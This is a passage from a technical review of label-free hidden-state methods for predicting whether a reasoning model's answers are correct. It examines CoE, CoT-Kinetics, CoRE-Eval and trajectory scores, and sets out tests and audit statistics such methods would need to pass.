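|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the label-free geometric scores did far worse than the probe and TRACED. But the results varied greatly between models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CoE beat the probe, while CoT-Kinetics tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones.

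R1-Distill-Llama-8B also appears in Bi and colleagues' experiments, so it is possible to compare the original and later AUROCs directly:

| Score | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, later | TheoremQA, original | TheoremQA, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| CoE | 0.63 (R), 0.64 (C) | 0.57 | 0.51 (R), 0.58 (C) | 0.61 |
| CoT-Kinetics | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

In the later tests, the geometric scores did worse on GSM8K and entropy did better. The opposite happened on TheoremQA, so the later tests were not harder for the geometric scores on both datasets.

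Chance could account for some of the differences. Jiang and colleagues describe test sets of 200 samples, with equal numbers of right and wrong traces. An AUROC of about 0.62 on such a set has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so a change from 0.68 to 0.62 could easily be due to chance. The gap between 0.62 and the probe's 0.80 is too large for chance to explain.

How they selected traces could also matter. They generated ten traces for each question and excluded any that hadn't finished. Balancing right and wrong traces doesn't by itself affect AUROC. But they describe their traces as "paired", and if this means each question contributed both right and wrong traces, a score could no longer do well merely by detecting hard questions. That would fit the lower results for CoE and CoT-Kinetics on GSM8K, but it doesn't easily explain why entropy improved, since entropy also tends to be higher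 on hard questions.

The later results also show signs of errors. The paper defines one baseline as the average log-probability of the generated tokens and another, perplexity, as the exponential of its negative. These must rank answers identically, so their AUROCs should be equal, but they are 0.742 and 0.610 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K, and 0.327 and 0.627 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on TheoremQA. At least one baseline must therefore differ from its description. In four of 24 combinations of model and dataset, CoT-Kinetics has an AUPR of exactly 0.5000 and an FPR@95 of exactly 0.8500, which look more like default values than measurements.

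The comparison may also have been unfair to CoT-Kinetics. Jiang and colleagues report that they tuned every baseline on held-out labelled data. With a very large $\gamma$, CoT-Kinetics ranks answers in the same order as entropy, so thorough tuning should have made it perform at least about as well as entropy. Yet on social-reasoning questions with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, entropy had an AUROC of 0.67 and CoT-Kinetics had 0.31. Either the tuning covered too narrow a range of values or the implementation differed from the original.

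Neither set of results settles how good these scores are, especially since each team was testing its own method against others. A comparison on the same traces by researchers with no method of their own would be more informative.

### Deliberate thinking as an explanation

Wang and colleagues motivate CoE with the psychological distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. They suggest that correct answers come from more deliberate thinking, so the path through the layers should be more winding.

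In the ablation, distance alone ranked right answers above wrong ones for nearly every model and subject area. This included mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B-Instruct, where distance alone had an AUROC of 0.75 and CoE-C 0.77, compared with 0.38 for CoE-R. The angles therefore caused CoE-R's failure there, and the association between long paths and right answers is more reliable than that failure suggests.

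But the association doesn't show that the model deliberated. These models pass every token through the same number of layers, whether the question is easy or hard, so a long path means that the vector changed a lot along the way, not that the model did more work. Reasoning models do spend more computation on some questions by writing more tokens, but CoE and CoT-Kinetics average over tokens, so they would return the same scores if someone shuffled the order of the tokens' stored hidden states.

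Averaging can also hide changes between layers. If half of the tokens' hidden states move in one direction and the other half move equally far in the opposite direction, the average stays the same. Bi and colleagues write that the average preserves the core meaning "without information loss", which can't be right in general, since many different sets of vectors have the same average. Their results show only that averaging worked better than using the last token.

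### Kinetic energy as an explanation

Bi and colleagues compare the averaged hidden state to a particle moving through a force field. They interpret a large step as meaningful exploration and a large change between steps as active correction. They expect sound reasoning to have plenty of both.

The formula has little to do with kinetic energy in physics. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, while $\tau$ grows in proportion to speed itself, and a particle's kinetic energy doesn't depend on whether its path bends. $\kappa$ increases when the path bends, but also when the particle speeds up or slows down on a straight path.

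Suppose the average hidden state moves from (1, 0) to (0, 2) in a straight line. If it covers half the distance in each of two layers, the geometric part of CoT-Kinetics is 1. If it covers the whole distance in the first layer and then stops, $\tau$ still adds up to 1 but $\kappa$ is also 1, so the total doubles to 2 even though the path is the same and nothing has been corrected.

*Detecting the Semantic Fixed Point* describes this kind of movement in language models. Their hidden states change a lot in the early layers and barely move after a certain point, which the paper interprets as the model having settled on its answer. A high value of $\kappa$ could therefore mean that the model settled abruptly, rather than that it kept correcting itself. These interpretations are nearly opposite, but both would predict higher scores for right answers if models settle faster on questions they can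 answer correctly. To decide between them, researchers could report in which layers the difference between right and wrong answers arises, which AUROC for the total score can't show.

GeoR's abstract gives a third description, that correct reasoning evolves coherently and errors follow "chaotic trajectories". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that large changes between steps are a good sign, unless GeoR uses these changes differently from CoT-Kinetics.

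Distances between raw hidden states may not measure changes in meaning. Jiang and colleagues point out that these distances can be dominated by a few outlier dimensions that have little effect on the model's predictions. If one of 3,584 numbers changes by 100 and each of the others changes by 1, that one number accounts for 74% of the squared distance. TRACED reduces this problem by weighting directions according to their effect on the next token, which requires no labels. CoE and CoT-Kinetics could use the same weighting. If their advantage then disappeared, it would have come from movements that barely affect what the model writes.

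## Changes in hidden states from one reasoning step to the next

CoE and CoT-Kinetics average hidden states over the trace, so they ignore the order in which the model wrote it. The methods in this section keep that order. They take one hidden state per reasoning step, or one average per segment of text, and track how it changes from the start of the trace to the end. This trajectory can reveal that a model is repeating the same reasoning without making progress. It is harder to establish that it also reveals wrong answers, partly because wrong answers tend to follow longer traces, and length alone changes the trajectory's shape.

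### How CoRE-Eval detects a loop

The early-stopping algorithm in *CoRE*, which appeared in July 2025, is called CoRE-Eval and works as follows:

1. Split the trace into steps as the model writes it, and take the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each step. Call this vector $h_t$.
2. Compute the distance $\delta_t = \|h_{t+1} - h_t\|$ and the cosine $c_t$ of the angle between $h_t$ and $h_{t+1}$.
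3. Combine them into one signal, $z_t = \delta_t(1 - c_t)$, which is large when the hidden state moves far and changes direction.
4. Within a sliding window of 32 steps, correlate the signal with a copy of itself delayed by 1, 2, and so on up to 8 steps. Keep the highest correlation, $\rho_t$, and the delay that produced it.
5. If $\rho_t$ stays at 0.7 or above and the best delay stays the same for eight steps in a row, declare a cycle.
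6. Insert the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by "Final Answer:", so that the model has to answer.

If a model keeps repeating the same three steps, $z$ might be 4, 1, 2, 4, 1, 2 and so on. The correlation with the delayed copy is about −0.5 at a delay of one or two steps and 1 at a delay of three, so the algorithm finds a cycle of three steps. In one of the paper's examples, the distances and cosines began to oscillate around step 184, where the model was repeating the same binomial expansion.

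*CoRE* interprets a high correlation as a return to an earlier state, but $z$ records only the size and angle of each move. Suppose a model tests 20 values of $n$, substituting each value in one step and simplifying in the next. If substituting always moves the hidden state further than simplifying, $z$ alternates between high and low values, and the algorithm finds a two-step cycle even though the model is making progress. The algorithm would also miss a real loop if the model switched back and forth between exactly two states. Every move would have the same size and angle, so all values of $z$ would be equal and the correlation would be undefined.

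### Accuracy and length

The tests used three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, on GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) and AIME 2024. The table shows accuracy without and with CoRE-Eval, and the change in the number of tokens.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 90.8% → 92.1% (−28%) | 85.0% → 88.3% (−33%) | 50.0% → 50.0% (−14%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 92.3% → 90.8% (−30%) | 86.5% → 87.3% (−21%) | 50.0% → 53.3% (−15%) |
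| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95.8% → 96.5% (−21%) | 87.1% → 90.6% (−36%) | 60.0% → 70.0% (−25%) |

The paper reports an average accuracy gain of around 10% in the abstract but 3.58% in the body, and the nine pairs of results in its table give an average gain of 2.4 points. The only ten-point gain is on AIME, where it amounts to three more correct answers out of 30.

The token limit, which was 16,384 for AIME and 8,192 for the other two datasets, probably explains why accuracy rises even though stopping early gives the model less time to reason. A model stuck in a loop reaches the limit without answering and gets no credit. If CoRE-Eval makes it answer, it has some chance of being right. The paper doesn't compare this with forcing an answer at the limit, which might recover much of the accuracy but would save no tokens.

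Runaway loops probably explain much of the saving in tokens too. The algorithm needs a full window and then eight steps in a row, so as described it can't stop a trace before about the 40th step. The 14-billion-parameter model's GSM8K traces averaged only 597 tokens, and most were presumably too short to trigger it. But if 3% of the traces looped until the limit of 8,192 tokens, they would contribute 246 tokens to that average. The models always chose the most probable token, which tends to produce more loops than random sampling, so the savings may be smaller in ordinary use.

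CoRE-Eval has no training stage, but labels influenced its settings. The window length and the maximum delay came from inspecting traces for 70 problems that the evaluation left out. The threshold of 0.7 and the requirement of eight steps were the values that gave the best accuracy in a comparison. The average length with those values was 1,906 tokens, the same as the 7-billion-parameter model's on MATH-500, so the comparison probably used the test problems. The same settings also worked on two other datasets, where the smallest model solved six more of 83 competition problems with 18% fewer tokens and three more of 164 programming tasks with 28% fewer.

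### Whether a loop means a wrong answer

Repetition is a sign of wasted reasoning, but the answer may still be right, as when a model finds it and then checks it again and again. A model can also reach a wrong answer without repeating itself. The model that adds 20% to a £40 sale price needs only a couple of steps to reach its wrong answer of £48, so CoRE-Eval has no repetition to detect.

*CoRE* examines how a model can assess the correctness of its own reasoning without labels, but CoRE-Eval doesn't give the finished answer a correctness score. The highest value of $\rho_t$ in a trace could serve as one. The paper reports only accuracy and length, though, so we don't know how well cycles separate right answers from wrong ones.

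One of its examples, a geometry problem from AIME, suggests that the connection is weak. Without early stopping, the model derived impossible equations such as 544 = 4048 and repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. When CoRE-Eval stopped it after 6,337 tokens and forced an answer, the model gave the right one, 197, but relied on the false claim that 272/2024 (about 0.13) equals 192/5 (38.4). The model may have remembered the answer from its training data. The loop began before the model had found a valid solution, and it didn't indicate whether the eventual answer would be right.

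A rule based on confidence can stop the model immediately at a confident error, whereas a loop detector such as CoRE-Eval lets it continue as long as its reasoning doesn't repeat. *CoRE* also tested DEER, which stops when the model is confident in a trial answer. DEER saved more tokens than CoRE-Eval in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset but was less accurate in all nine. The comparison used a reimplementation of DEER because the official code wasn't available.

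### Movement over a whole trace

Vilas and colleagues propose three trajectory scores that do judge answers. They divide the trace into segments of 500 tokens and average the hidden states within each, which gives vectors $s_1, \ldots, s_N$ in every layer. Let $v_n = s_n - s_{n-1}$ be the move to segment $n$, and $u = s_N - s_1$ the move from the first segment to the last. The scores are

$$\text{Net} = \frac{\|u\|}{N}, \qquad \text{Cumulative} = \sum_{n=2}^{N}\|v_n\|, \qquad \text{Aligned} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\cos(v_n, u)$$

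averaged over layers. Aligned Change is high when each move points in the direction of the overall move.

They tested three open reasoning models on GPQA, AIME 2025 and route-planning problems. Correct answers tended to have higher Net and Aligned Change but lower Cumulative Change, so their hidden states ended further from where they started after less total movement. The mean AUROCs were 0.71 for Net, 0.73 for Aligned and 0.74 for Cumulative Change with its sign reversed. Two scores based on changes between layers, similar to those in CoE, reached 0.58 and 0.67 on the same traces.

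None of these scores requires training, but using them to accept answers did require labels. In one experiment, the program generated up to five traces per question and accepted the first one whose score passed a threshold set on labelled questions. If none passed, it took a majority vote. Accuracy was on average 2.6 points higher than with a vote among all five, and the program used 48% fewer tokens. In another experiment, a classifier trained on labels chose which of five traces to continue after 2,000 tokens, which used 61% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 2.1 points.

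### Classifiers trained on trajectories

Two studies reported higher AUROCs, but their classifiers were trained on answers labeled right or wrong, so these AUROCs are not evidence for label-free methods. The results still help show when information about correctness appears in a trace.

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to label its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and recorded the hidden state just before each label and just before the final answer. On GSM8K, right and wrong solutions began with moves of almost the same size and diverged later:

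| Move | Mean distance, right | Mean distance, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Last step to final answer | 115.0 | 101.6 |

A classifier trained on the last of these changes and the hidden state before the answer reached an AUROC of 0.87 at its best layer and averaged 0.83 over all layers. One trained on the first two steps averaged 0.63. Most of the information is therefore available only once the reasoning is over, so a classifier can use it to flag an answer but not to save much computation.

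The classifier's performance depended heavily on the setting. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on MATH-500 and to 0.64 on MMLU. It was lowest, at 0.60, on GSM8K solutions that the model wrote without a prescribed format, so changing the format lowered AUROC more than using harder problems did.

The model usually failed to correct the wrong answers that the classifier flagged. Sun and colleagues used the classifier to select 12% of the GSM8K answers and had the model add another step to each. This corrected 26 of the 90 wrong answers in that group but made 14 right ones wrong, for a net gain of 0.9 points in accuracy. Adding a step to every solution lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

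Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, report a signal that appears much earlier in the trace. They generated three traces for each of 86 MATH-500 problems with three Qwen2.5 models, which are ordinary language models prompted to think step by step. From the first fifth of each trace, they computed seven features of the trajectory, including its average position, its first and last states, and its average speed. A classifier trained on these features predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 for the small, medium and large models, respectively.

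But half of the 86 problems came from the easiest of MATH's five levels and half from the hardest, so a classifier could do well just by recognising hard problems. The largest model gave 124 right and 5 wrong answers to easy problems, and 62 right and 67 wrong answers to hard ones. Scoring every answer to an easy problem 1 and every answer to a hard one 0 gives an AUROC of 0.80, since 67% of the right answers were to easy problems and 93% of the wrong answers were to hard ones. The table shows the same calculation for the other two models.

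| Model | Easy or hard, nothing else | Trajectory, first fifth | Trajectory, whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

For the middle model, the difficulty level alone did better than the early trajectory and about as well as the full trajectory. For the other two, the trajectory added 8 to 10 points, some of which could come from finer differences in difficulty within each half. The classifier did almost as well using only the first 64 tokens, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.88. The model has hardly begun to solve the problem at that point, which also suggests that the classifier relies mostly on difficulty. A test on the hard problems alone would separate the two explanations better.

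Masoomi and colleagues also found that their classifier beat CoE on the same traces, by 0.91 to 0.76 for the largest model. The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labels and CoE was not.

### Why longer paths look less direct

Hard problems also lead to longer traces, and longer traces are more often wrong. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the model got 96% of its two-step solutions right and 68% of its seven-step solutions. Any measurement that changes with length will therefore correlate with correctness, even if it contains no other information about the reasoning.

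Trajectory measurements change with the number of steps. Suppose a hidden state moves one unit in a random direction at each step. After $n$ steps its path is $n$ units long, but it ends only about $\sqrt{n}$ units from where it started because the steps partly cancel. Directness, the distance from start to end divided by the length of the path, is therefore about $1/\sqrt{n}$. It is about 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400, although the steps are equally random in both trajectories.

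Random movement of this kind would affect all three of Vilas and colleagues' scores:

| Score | 2,500 tokens (5 segments) | 8,500 tokens (17 segments) |
|---|---|---|
| Net Change | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cumulative Change | 4 | 16 |
| Aligned Change | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The shorter trace looks more likely to be correct on all of the scores. Dividing by the number of segments doesn't remove the effect of length from Net Change, because the distance covered grows more slowly than the number of segments. A trace with only two segments always has an Aligned Change of 1, since its single move is also its overall move. All of these methods have little input when a model solves a problem with little written reasoning.

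Vilas and colleagues tested length by choosing the shortest of five traces. This was 1.4 points less accurate on average than a majority vote, and they conclude that length alone is unreliable. But this test compares traces for the same question, while their AUROCs cover answers to many questions. Length could be a poor way to choose among five traces and still separate easy questions from hard ones. The AUROC of the token count on the same traces would show how much the hidden states add to what length already predicts.

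### Correcting for length

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, studied how directness changes with difficulty after accounting for length. They used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. They measured each problem's difficulty by how often 32 models solved it. At every tenth token, they recorded the hidden states of six reasoning models and of the ordinary models paired with them.

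For each model and layer, they averaged directness over several runs of problem $i$ to get $\bar{D}_i$, and fitted a line that predicts it from the average number of tokens $N_i$:

$$\bar{D}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The residual $\varepsilon_i$ is positive if the trajectory is more direct than usual for its length. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between the residuals and difficulty.

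The following four invented problems show how the correction can reverse a result. The fitted line starts at 0.100 for 1,000 tokens and falls by 0.020 each time the length doubles.

| Difficulty | Tokens | Directness | Expected from length | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 1,000 | 0.097 | 0.100 | −0.003 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 0.055 | 0.060 | −0.005 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.087 | 0.080 | +0.007 |
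| 4 (hardest) | 8,000 | 0.041 | 0.040 | +0.001 |

The rank correlation between difficulty and directness is −0.8, so harder problems seem to have less direct trajectories. But using the residuals instead of raw directness changes the correlation to +0.6. The two harder problems have trajectories slightly more direct than their length would suggest.

The real data showed a similar change. In programming, the median correlation for the reasoning models went from −0.73 to +0.41. It also went from negative to positive in the other two areas, reaching +0.26 in satisfiability but only +0.05 in mathematics, where the link essentially disappeared. For the ordinary models, the corrected medians were −0.04 in programming, −0.11 in mathematics and +0.24 in satisfiability. Reasoning models therefore differed clearly from ordinary ones only in programming.

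The result depends somewhat on the form of the correction. Gjølbye and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other corrections, and the gap between reasoning and ordinary models in programming remained under all three, although its size varied. Replacing $\log N$ with $N^{-1/2}$ gave nearly the same ranking of models (a correlation of 0.96 with the original). Taking logarithms of both directness and length, which would be exact if directness fell as any power of length, gave a ranking unrelated to the original (−0.003). Comparing only traces of similar length gave a partly opposite ranking (−0.62). It is safe to conclude that the strong negative link in the raw data is largely due to length, but the positive link that replaces it is less certain.

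They could not find the cause of this link either. The corrected correlation did not change when they removed all the information about difficulty that a linear probe could extract from the hidden states. In the four models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the link in programming was closely associated with how often the model changed strategy or expressed doubt. Hesitation in the text is therefore not a reliable guide to the shape of the trajectory, since it might be expected to make the path less direct.

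### Consequences for scores of correctness

Several methods treat a hidden-state trajectory that covers little distance or bends sharply as a sign of error. If wrong traces are also longer, much of these methods' accuracy may come from differences in length. Counting tokens could then give a similar result without access to hidden states, and would work with closed models that report how many reasoning tokens they used.

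TRACED, the method of Jiang and colleagues, divides displacement by the number of tokens, but the resulting score still depends on length. They found that displacement grew roughly as $T^{0.82}$ for right traces of $T$ tokens and $T^{0.53}$ for wrong ones, so the score falls with length in both groups. A wrong trace four times as long as another wrong trace has about half the score. The difference between the exponents suggests that right traces cover more distance than wrong ones of the same length. But TRACED measures displacement only in the directions it selected with labels, so right traces may not cover more distance in general.

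When problems were grouped by the number of steps they need, TRACED's AUROC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B was 0.775 for at most four steps, 0.748 for five to eight and 0.766 for more than eight. The number of steps a problem needs therefore can't explain the whole result. The number of tokens in the trace still might, because a model can write a short or a very long trace for the same problem.

Length also complicates Masoomi and colleagues' main measure of difficulty, the number of independent directions needed to capture most of the variation in a trajectory. This measure separated easy problems from hard ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. They checked the effects of layer choice and of responses cut off at the token limit, but not of length in general. Gjølbye and colleagues computed almost the same quantity. For reasoning models, correcting for length reduced its median correlation with difficulty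 from +0.65 to +0.18 in programming and from +0.58 to zero in satisfiability.

Sun and colleagues provide the best evidence of a signal beyond length. Their trajectory features predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.65 for the number of steps alone. When they resampled the data to balance the lengths of right and wrong solutions, the features still reached 0.847. Late hidden states therefore contained information about correctness that length did not, at least for one ordinary model on school mathematics when labels were used to extract it.

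These results do not show whether directness, corrected for length, is also linked to correctness. Gjølbye and colleagues analysed right and wrong traces separately, and in programming the link between difficulty and directness was positive in both groups (+0.40 and +0.10). But they did not test whether right traces are more direct than wrong ones of the same length, and they state that their measurements do not directly measure reasoning quality. If harder problems produce more direct paths at a given length, a length-corrected score that rewards directness could favour the problems that a model is most likely to get wrong. The correction needs only token counts and hidden states, so it could be applied to Vilas and colleagues' scores without labels. Labels would be needed only to check whether the corrected scores still predict which answers are right.

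## What a label-free method would have to show

Unlabelled data cannot establish that a score tracks correctness, so a method has to be shown to work on questions with known answers before anyone relies on it elsewhere. A high AUROC on one benchmark isn't enough, because labels may have influenced the settings, or the score may only detect hard questions. The score may also fail on other questions, or once somebody optimises for it. The six tests below are meant to rule out these possibilities.

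### Fix the settings before looking at test labels

Researchers must choose a direction for every score, and usually layers, weights or a threshold too. If they use the test labels to make these choices, even a useless score can seem to work. Suppose a model has 28 layers, the test set has 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and each layer gives an independent score with no information about correctness. Each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. A researcher who picks the best layer, and reverses the score if that helps, will typically report an AUROC of about 0.59.

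In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) describe entering a competition to predict whether a reasoning model's correct answer to a mathematics problem is robust, meaning that the model still responds correctly when somebody rewords the problem or adds a contradictory premise. This task differs from predicting correctness but has the same pitfalls. The competition's own probe had a published accuracy of 58.4%, but its accuracy averaged 50.1% across layers and was 55.2% when the layer was chosen on separate data.

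To pass this test, researchers would write down the formula, the tokens to average, the layers, the weights, the direction and the rule for setting the threshold. They could make these choices using labels from other domains. They could also use unlabelled answers from the test domain, for example to put two terms on the same scale or to accept the highest-scoring 80% of answers. Somebody else would keep the answer key and use it once.

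Researchers should also say in advance what result would count as failure. Ishraq and colleagues wanted more labelled examples, so they had one model rewrite problems and three others check the rewrites. The team registered beforehand that at least 90% of the rewrites had to pass the check, and that the resulting labels had to agree with the organisers' labels with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.4. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1.) Pass rates ranged from 74% to 88% across four types of rewrite, and kappa was 0.20. Without a registered standard, 88% might have seemed good enough, but the team left these labels out of its entries, despite having generated almost 100,000 answers to rewritten problems.

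They were less strict about their own score. It estimates from hidden states how long a reference model would reason about a problem and treats problems that need less reasoning as robust. They trained it without robustness labels but, as they acknowledge, chose its direction using the same labelled data on which they later reported an AUROC of 0.88.

Labels can also leak through a leaderboard. To set their thresholds, Ishraq and colleagues needed to know how many of each model's hidden test cases were robust. They submitted "not robust" for all 14 cases and got 7 right, then switched the prediction to "robust" for one model at a time. If the number right rose to 8, that model had one more robust case than non-robust cases. Only two possible patterns of hidden labels fit the 17 results they recorded from these and other submissions.

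### Beat simpler scores and separate answers to the same question

Suppose a model answers 50 easy and 50 hard questions ten times each, and a score gives every answer to an easy question 1 and every answer to a hard question 0.

| Questions | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 450 | 50 | 1 |
| 50 hard | 50 | 450 | 0 |

A random right answer belongs to an easy question 90% of the time, and a random wrong answer belongs to a hard one 90% of the time. Counting ties as half,

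$$\text{AUROC} = 0.9 \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.90$$

This looks excellent, but all ten answers to any one question have the same score, so the AUROC within each question is 0.5.

Researchers can measure this directly by sampling, say, 16 answers to each question, dropping the questions on which all 16 are right or all are wrong, and averaging the per-question AUROC over the rest. This takes no extra labels on an ordinary benchmark, because they can grade all 16 answers against the same entry in the answer key.

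A score that fails this test can still be useful to a reviewer if, on the same answers, it beats alternatives that take little compute, including token count, token entropy and a prediction of difficulty from the question alone. Because length alone affects trajectory scores, researchers should also group traces by length and compute the AUROC within each group.

Ishraq and colleagues' results show why the choice of baseline matters. Their score was right on 28 of 34 labelled cases, compared with 18 for a constant guess for each model. But a prediction based only on the number of characters in the problem was right on 24, so the hidden states account for at most four extra correct cases, not ten. On 37 cases from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, the score was right on 26 and problem length on 27.

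### Detect confident errors

Entropy and voting already catch many of the mistakes over which a model hesitates, so the more useful test is on confident errors alone.

One way to test a method is to sample 20 answers to each question, keep only the questions with a unanimous answer, and measure how well the method's score separates the wrong answers from the right ones. The right answers must be unanimous too, because comparing unanimous wrong answers with all right answers can push semantic entropy's AUROC below 0.5, as in some of Tan and colleagues' tests. When both groups are unanimous, semantic entropy is zero for every question and its AUROC is exactly 0.5, which is correct because agreement can't distinguish the two groups.

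This test needs many questions. In the study of financial exams, about 6% of the consistent answers were wrong. At that rate, 1,000 unanimous answers would include about 60 errors, and an AUROC of 0.65 would have a standard error of roughly 0.04. A sample that size could distinguish 0.65 from chance but not from 0.70. Somebody should also recheck the answer key for each of the 60 apparent errors.

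A method with an AUROC of 0.65 could still miss most confident errors. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that sent 5% of the right answers to a reviewer would send only about 14% of the confident errors. Researchers should therefore report the share of confident errors caught at a realistic threshold, as well as the AUROC.

### Work on new domains, models and answer formats

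When Ishraq and colleagues applied their score to a second set of problems, from the MATH dataset, its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.35. That is worse than chance, so reversing the score would have given better results on that set. The average of the two AUROCs, 0.61, would obscure this failure because it looks like a weak but usable signal.

The researchers suggest that the score may have measured difficulty equally well on both sets, while the link between difficulty and the label reversed. Most labels on the second set depended on one type of rewrite, which the organisers had applied to 88% of the easiest problems but only 45% of the hardest, so easy problems had more chances to fail. On the 39 problems without this rewrite, the original pattern returned, but the researchers chose that subset after seeing the reversal. The same thing could happen with correctness, because a score that mainly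 detects difficulty would do badly on trick questions that look easy.

Careful statistics on one set of questions don't solve this problem. The best of twelve measures of how familiar a question was to the model had an AUROC of 0.87 on the available labels (p = 0.001 after adjusting for the choice among twelve). It then got only 4 of the 14 hidden cases right, while a simpler measure that had failed the earlier check got 10.

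A method's accuracy can also depend on how questions arrive. One version of the simpler measure ranked each model's problems against one another, and it got 12 of 14 right when it received them as a batch. When the competition switched to one problem at a time, the method had nothing to rank, so it could only make the same prediction for every problem from a model, which got 9 of 14 right.

A reasonable design would test every combination of, say, five domains and four models from different developers, with numerical, multiple-choice and written answers among the domains. Researchers would use the same settings throughout and report the result for each combination, not just the average. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers in each of the 20 combinations, chance alone would typically put the lowest AUROC about 0.07 below the average. For a method that averages 0.65, a result of 0.58 would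 not be surprising, but 0.35 would mean the method had failed.

### Pass a labelled audit

A user who wants to accept answers without reading them needs to know how many are wrong. To find out, the user can fix the threshold, draw 300 accepted answers at random and have somebody mark them. If a share $p$ of all accepted answers is wrong, the chance of finding no errors is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

If the error rate is $p = 1\%$, the chance of finding no errors among 300 answers is 4.9%. Finding no errors therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. One error raises the bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

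As a rule of thumb, $n$ answers without an error give a bound of $3/n$. A bound of 0.1% takes 2,995 labels, and 0.01% takes 29,956. The true error rate also has to be well below the bound for the audit to succeed. A method that is wrong 0.5% of the time would get through 300 answers without an error only 22% of the time.

The bound applies only to questions like those in the sample. It also assumes that the user didn't audit several methods and pick the one that did best. If someone audits five separate methods that are each wrong 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of them shows no errors in 300 is 22%.

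#### Checking probabilities

If a method reports probabilities, the audit also has to check whether they are right at each level of confidence, which takes more labels. *The Verification Tax* works out how many. As before, $\varepsilon$ is the model's error rate, $m$ the number of labelled answers and $L$ the limit on how fast the calibration gap can change. With a random sample, the best achievable error in estimating the calibration error is roughly

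$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}$$

The cube root comes from balancing two sources of error. Suppose the auditor sorts answers into $B$ groups by confidence. Wide groups combine answers that differ, which can add an error of up to $L/B$. Narrow groups contain few labels each, which adds noise of about $\sqrt{\varepsilon B/m}$. Setting the two equal gives $B = (L^2m/\varepsilon)^{1/3}$ and the rate above. With 300 labels, an error rate of 5% and $L = 1$, the estimate is off by about 0.055, which is as large as the error rate itself.

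Auditors can do better by choosing which answers to label. Calibration error averages the size of the gaps and ignores their sign, so noise in one group adds to the total instead of cancelling noise in another. In the paper's method, the auditor spends half the labels finding out at which levels of confidence the model is overconfident or underconfident. Once the auditor knows the signs, the remaining labels can go into a plain average in which noise does cancel. The rate becomes

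$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{m}}$$

which is about 0.013 in the same example. On MMLU, 2,000 labels chosen in this way estimated the calibration error of three models to within about 0.01.

The next table gives the number of labels needed to estimate calibration error to within half of the error rate, calculated from these rates with $L = 1$. The rates leave out constant factors, so only the growth from row to row is meaningful.

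| Error rate | Random labels | Chosen labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 40 |
| 1% | 80,000 | 400 |
| 0.1% | 8,000,000 | 4,000 |

The paper concludes that better models are harder to audit. This is true if the tolerance shrinks with the error rate, as it does in the table. For a fixed tolerance, such as two percentage points, both formulas imply that better models are easier to audit.

Below a certain number of labels, an audit cannot detect miscalibration at all. The paper puts the limit where the expected number of errors in the sample, $m\varepsilon$, is about 1. With an error rate of 0.1% and 300 labels, the expected number is 0.3, and 74% of audits would find no errors. If the error rate were twice as high, 55% would still find none, so an auditor could hardly tell the two rates apart.

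#### Choosing answers that are likely to be wrong

Labeling the most suspicious answers first finds errors faster, but it inflates the raw error rate. Suppose that a second model disagrees with 1,000 of 10,000 accepted answers. An auditor labels 150 of these and finds 15 errors, then labels 150 of the other 9,000 and finds none. The raw error rate is 15/300 = 5%. The disputed answers have an estimated error rate of 10% but make up only a tenth of the total, so the correct overall estimate is 10% × 0.1 = 1%.

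The auditor still can't rule out errors among the undisputed answers. Finding no errors in 150 of them gives an upper bound of 2% on their error rate, or up to 180 errors among the 9,000. Both models would share any such errors, so finding them requires labeling randomly chosen answers.

#### Whether an audited method is still label-free

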